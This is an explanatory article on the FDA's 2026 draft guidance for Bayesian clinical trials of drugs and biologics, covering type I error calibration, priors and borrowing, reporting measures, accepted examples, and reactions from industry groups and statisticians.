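Calibration to type I error suits trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, and can be useful where the prior expresses a lack of information. To show that the drug is better than the control, the company sets *a* to zero and finds the *c* that keeps the type I error rate at the chosen level, usually 2.5%. It also has to control the error rate across all interim looks and all the main outcomes.

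A company can instead interpret the posterior probability directly if its prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial. The regulator then decides whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. The thresholds can also depend on the drug's risks, the seriousness of the disease, or how the harm from approving a useless drug compares with that from rejecting a good one.

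When the FDA and the company agree that a trial doesn't need calibration to type I error, the company reports other measures:

- Bayesian power, the probability of success averaged over a design prior
- the probability that a declared success is correct
- the expected bias, the expected squared error and the width of the interval estimates.

The company should calculate these under several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. It can then show that wrong decisions remain very unlikely even when the design prior and the analysis prior differ. The simulations should also cover plausible conflicts between the prior and the data. Even if the FDA drops the 2.5% limit for a trial, it still expects to see how the design performs when the drug has no effect in the patients of interest.

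The company has to justify an informative prior before the trial starts. It should search for all relevant evidence by criteria set in advance, include evidence that gives reason for scepticism, and explain any exclusions. These steps address the selection problem in the two-trial example, where using only favourable results raised the overall error from 2.5% to 3.4%. The FDA also advises companies to decide the details of borrowing before they see the results they will borrow, where possible.

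After the trial, the company should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and different amounts of borrowing. It should also check for conflict between the prior and the data, and provide the code for its main analyses. For complex designs, the FDA wants a comparison with simpler ones, which would show whether the benefit of borrowing justified the added assumptions.

The guidance gives examples of borrowing that the FDA has accepted. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. Reviewers also accepted borrowing data from adults in supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, because the disease works similarly in children.

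### Status and reactions

The deadline for comments on the guidance was 13 March 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). The FDA's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), describes the guidance as a draft. In June 2026 the FDA revised its separate draft guidance on what counts as substantial evidence that a drug works. The revision allows some flexibility about the one-sided 2.5% threshold, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*.

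Most published comments on the Bayesian draft were favourable. The Pediatric Inclusion Alliance (2026), which campaigns for earlier inclusion of children in trials, welcomed it because many of the situations it covers arise in paediatric research. Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, praised the draft's examples and its detail on success criteria in its *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials* (2026), but also asked for examples of future uses. Writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, the statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-authors praised the FDA's efforts too, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

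RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the drug industry trade group PhRMA asked for more explanation, including visual aids and workshops. It also reported that another trade group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, had concerns about parts of the draft.

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician who once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the FDA, told Undark that "weakly informative" has no standard definition, and that he has reviewed studies whose supposedly weak priors strongly favoured one outcome. He said the FDA could insist on limits but has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines.

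The requirement to report the effective sample size partly addresses Greenland's first point. A company can call its prior weak, but in the 100-patient trial a reviewer would see whether it counted as much as data from 2 patients or from 50. The reviewer also needs the prior mean, which the FDA lists as another measure of influence, because the effective sample size doesn't show whether the prior favors the treatment. Greenland's second point is about how the FDA will apply its advice, which the wording of the guidance can't settle.

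There is little experience so far with trials that aren't calibrated to type I error. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), most successful Bayesian submissions have controlled it. The FDA's centre for medical devices has accepted Bayesian trials for longer, but Wilson and Mortillo report in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that it has recently been more comfortable with designs that companies can also justify by their control of type I error.
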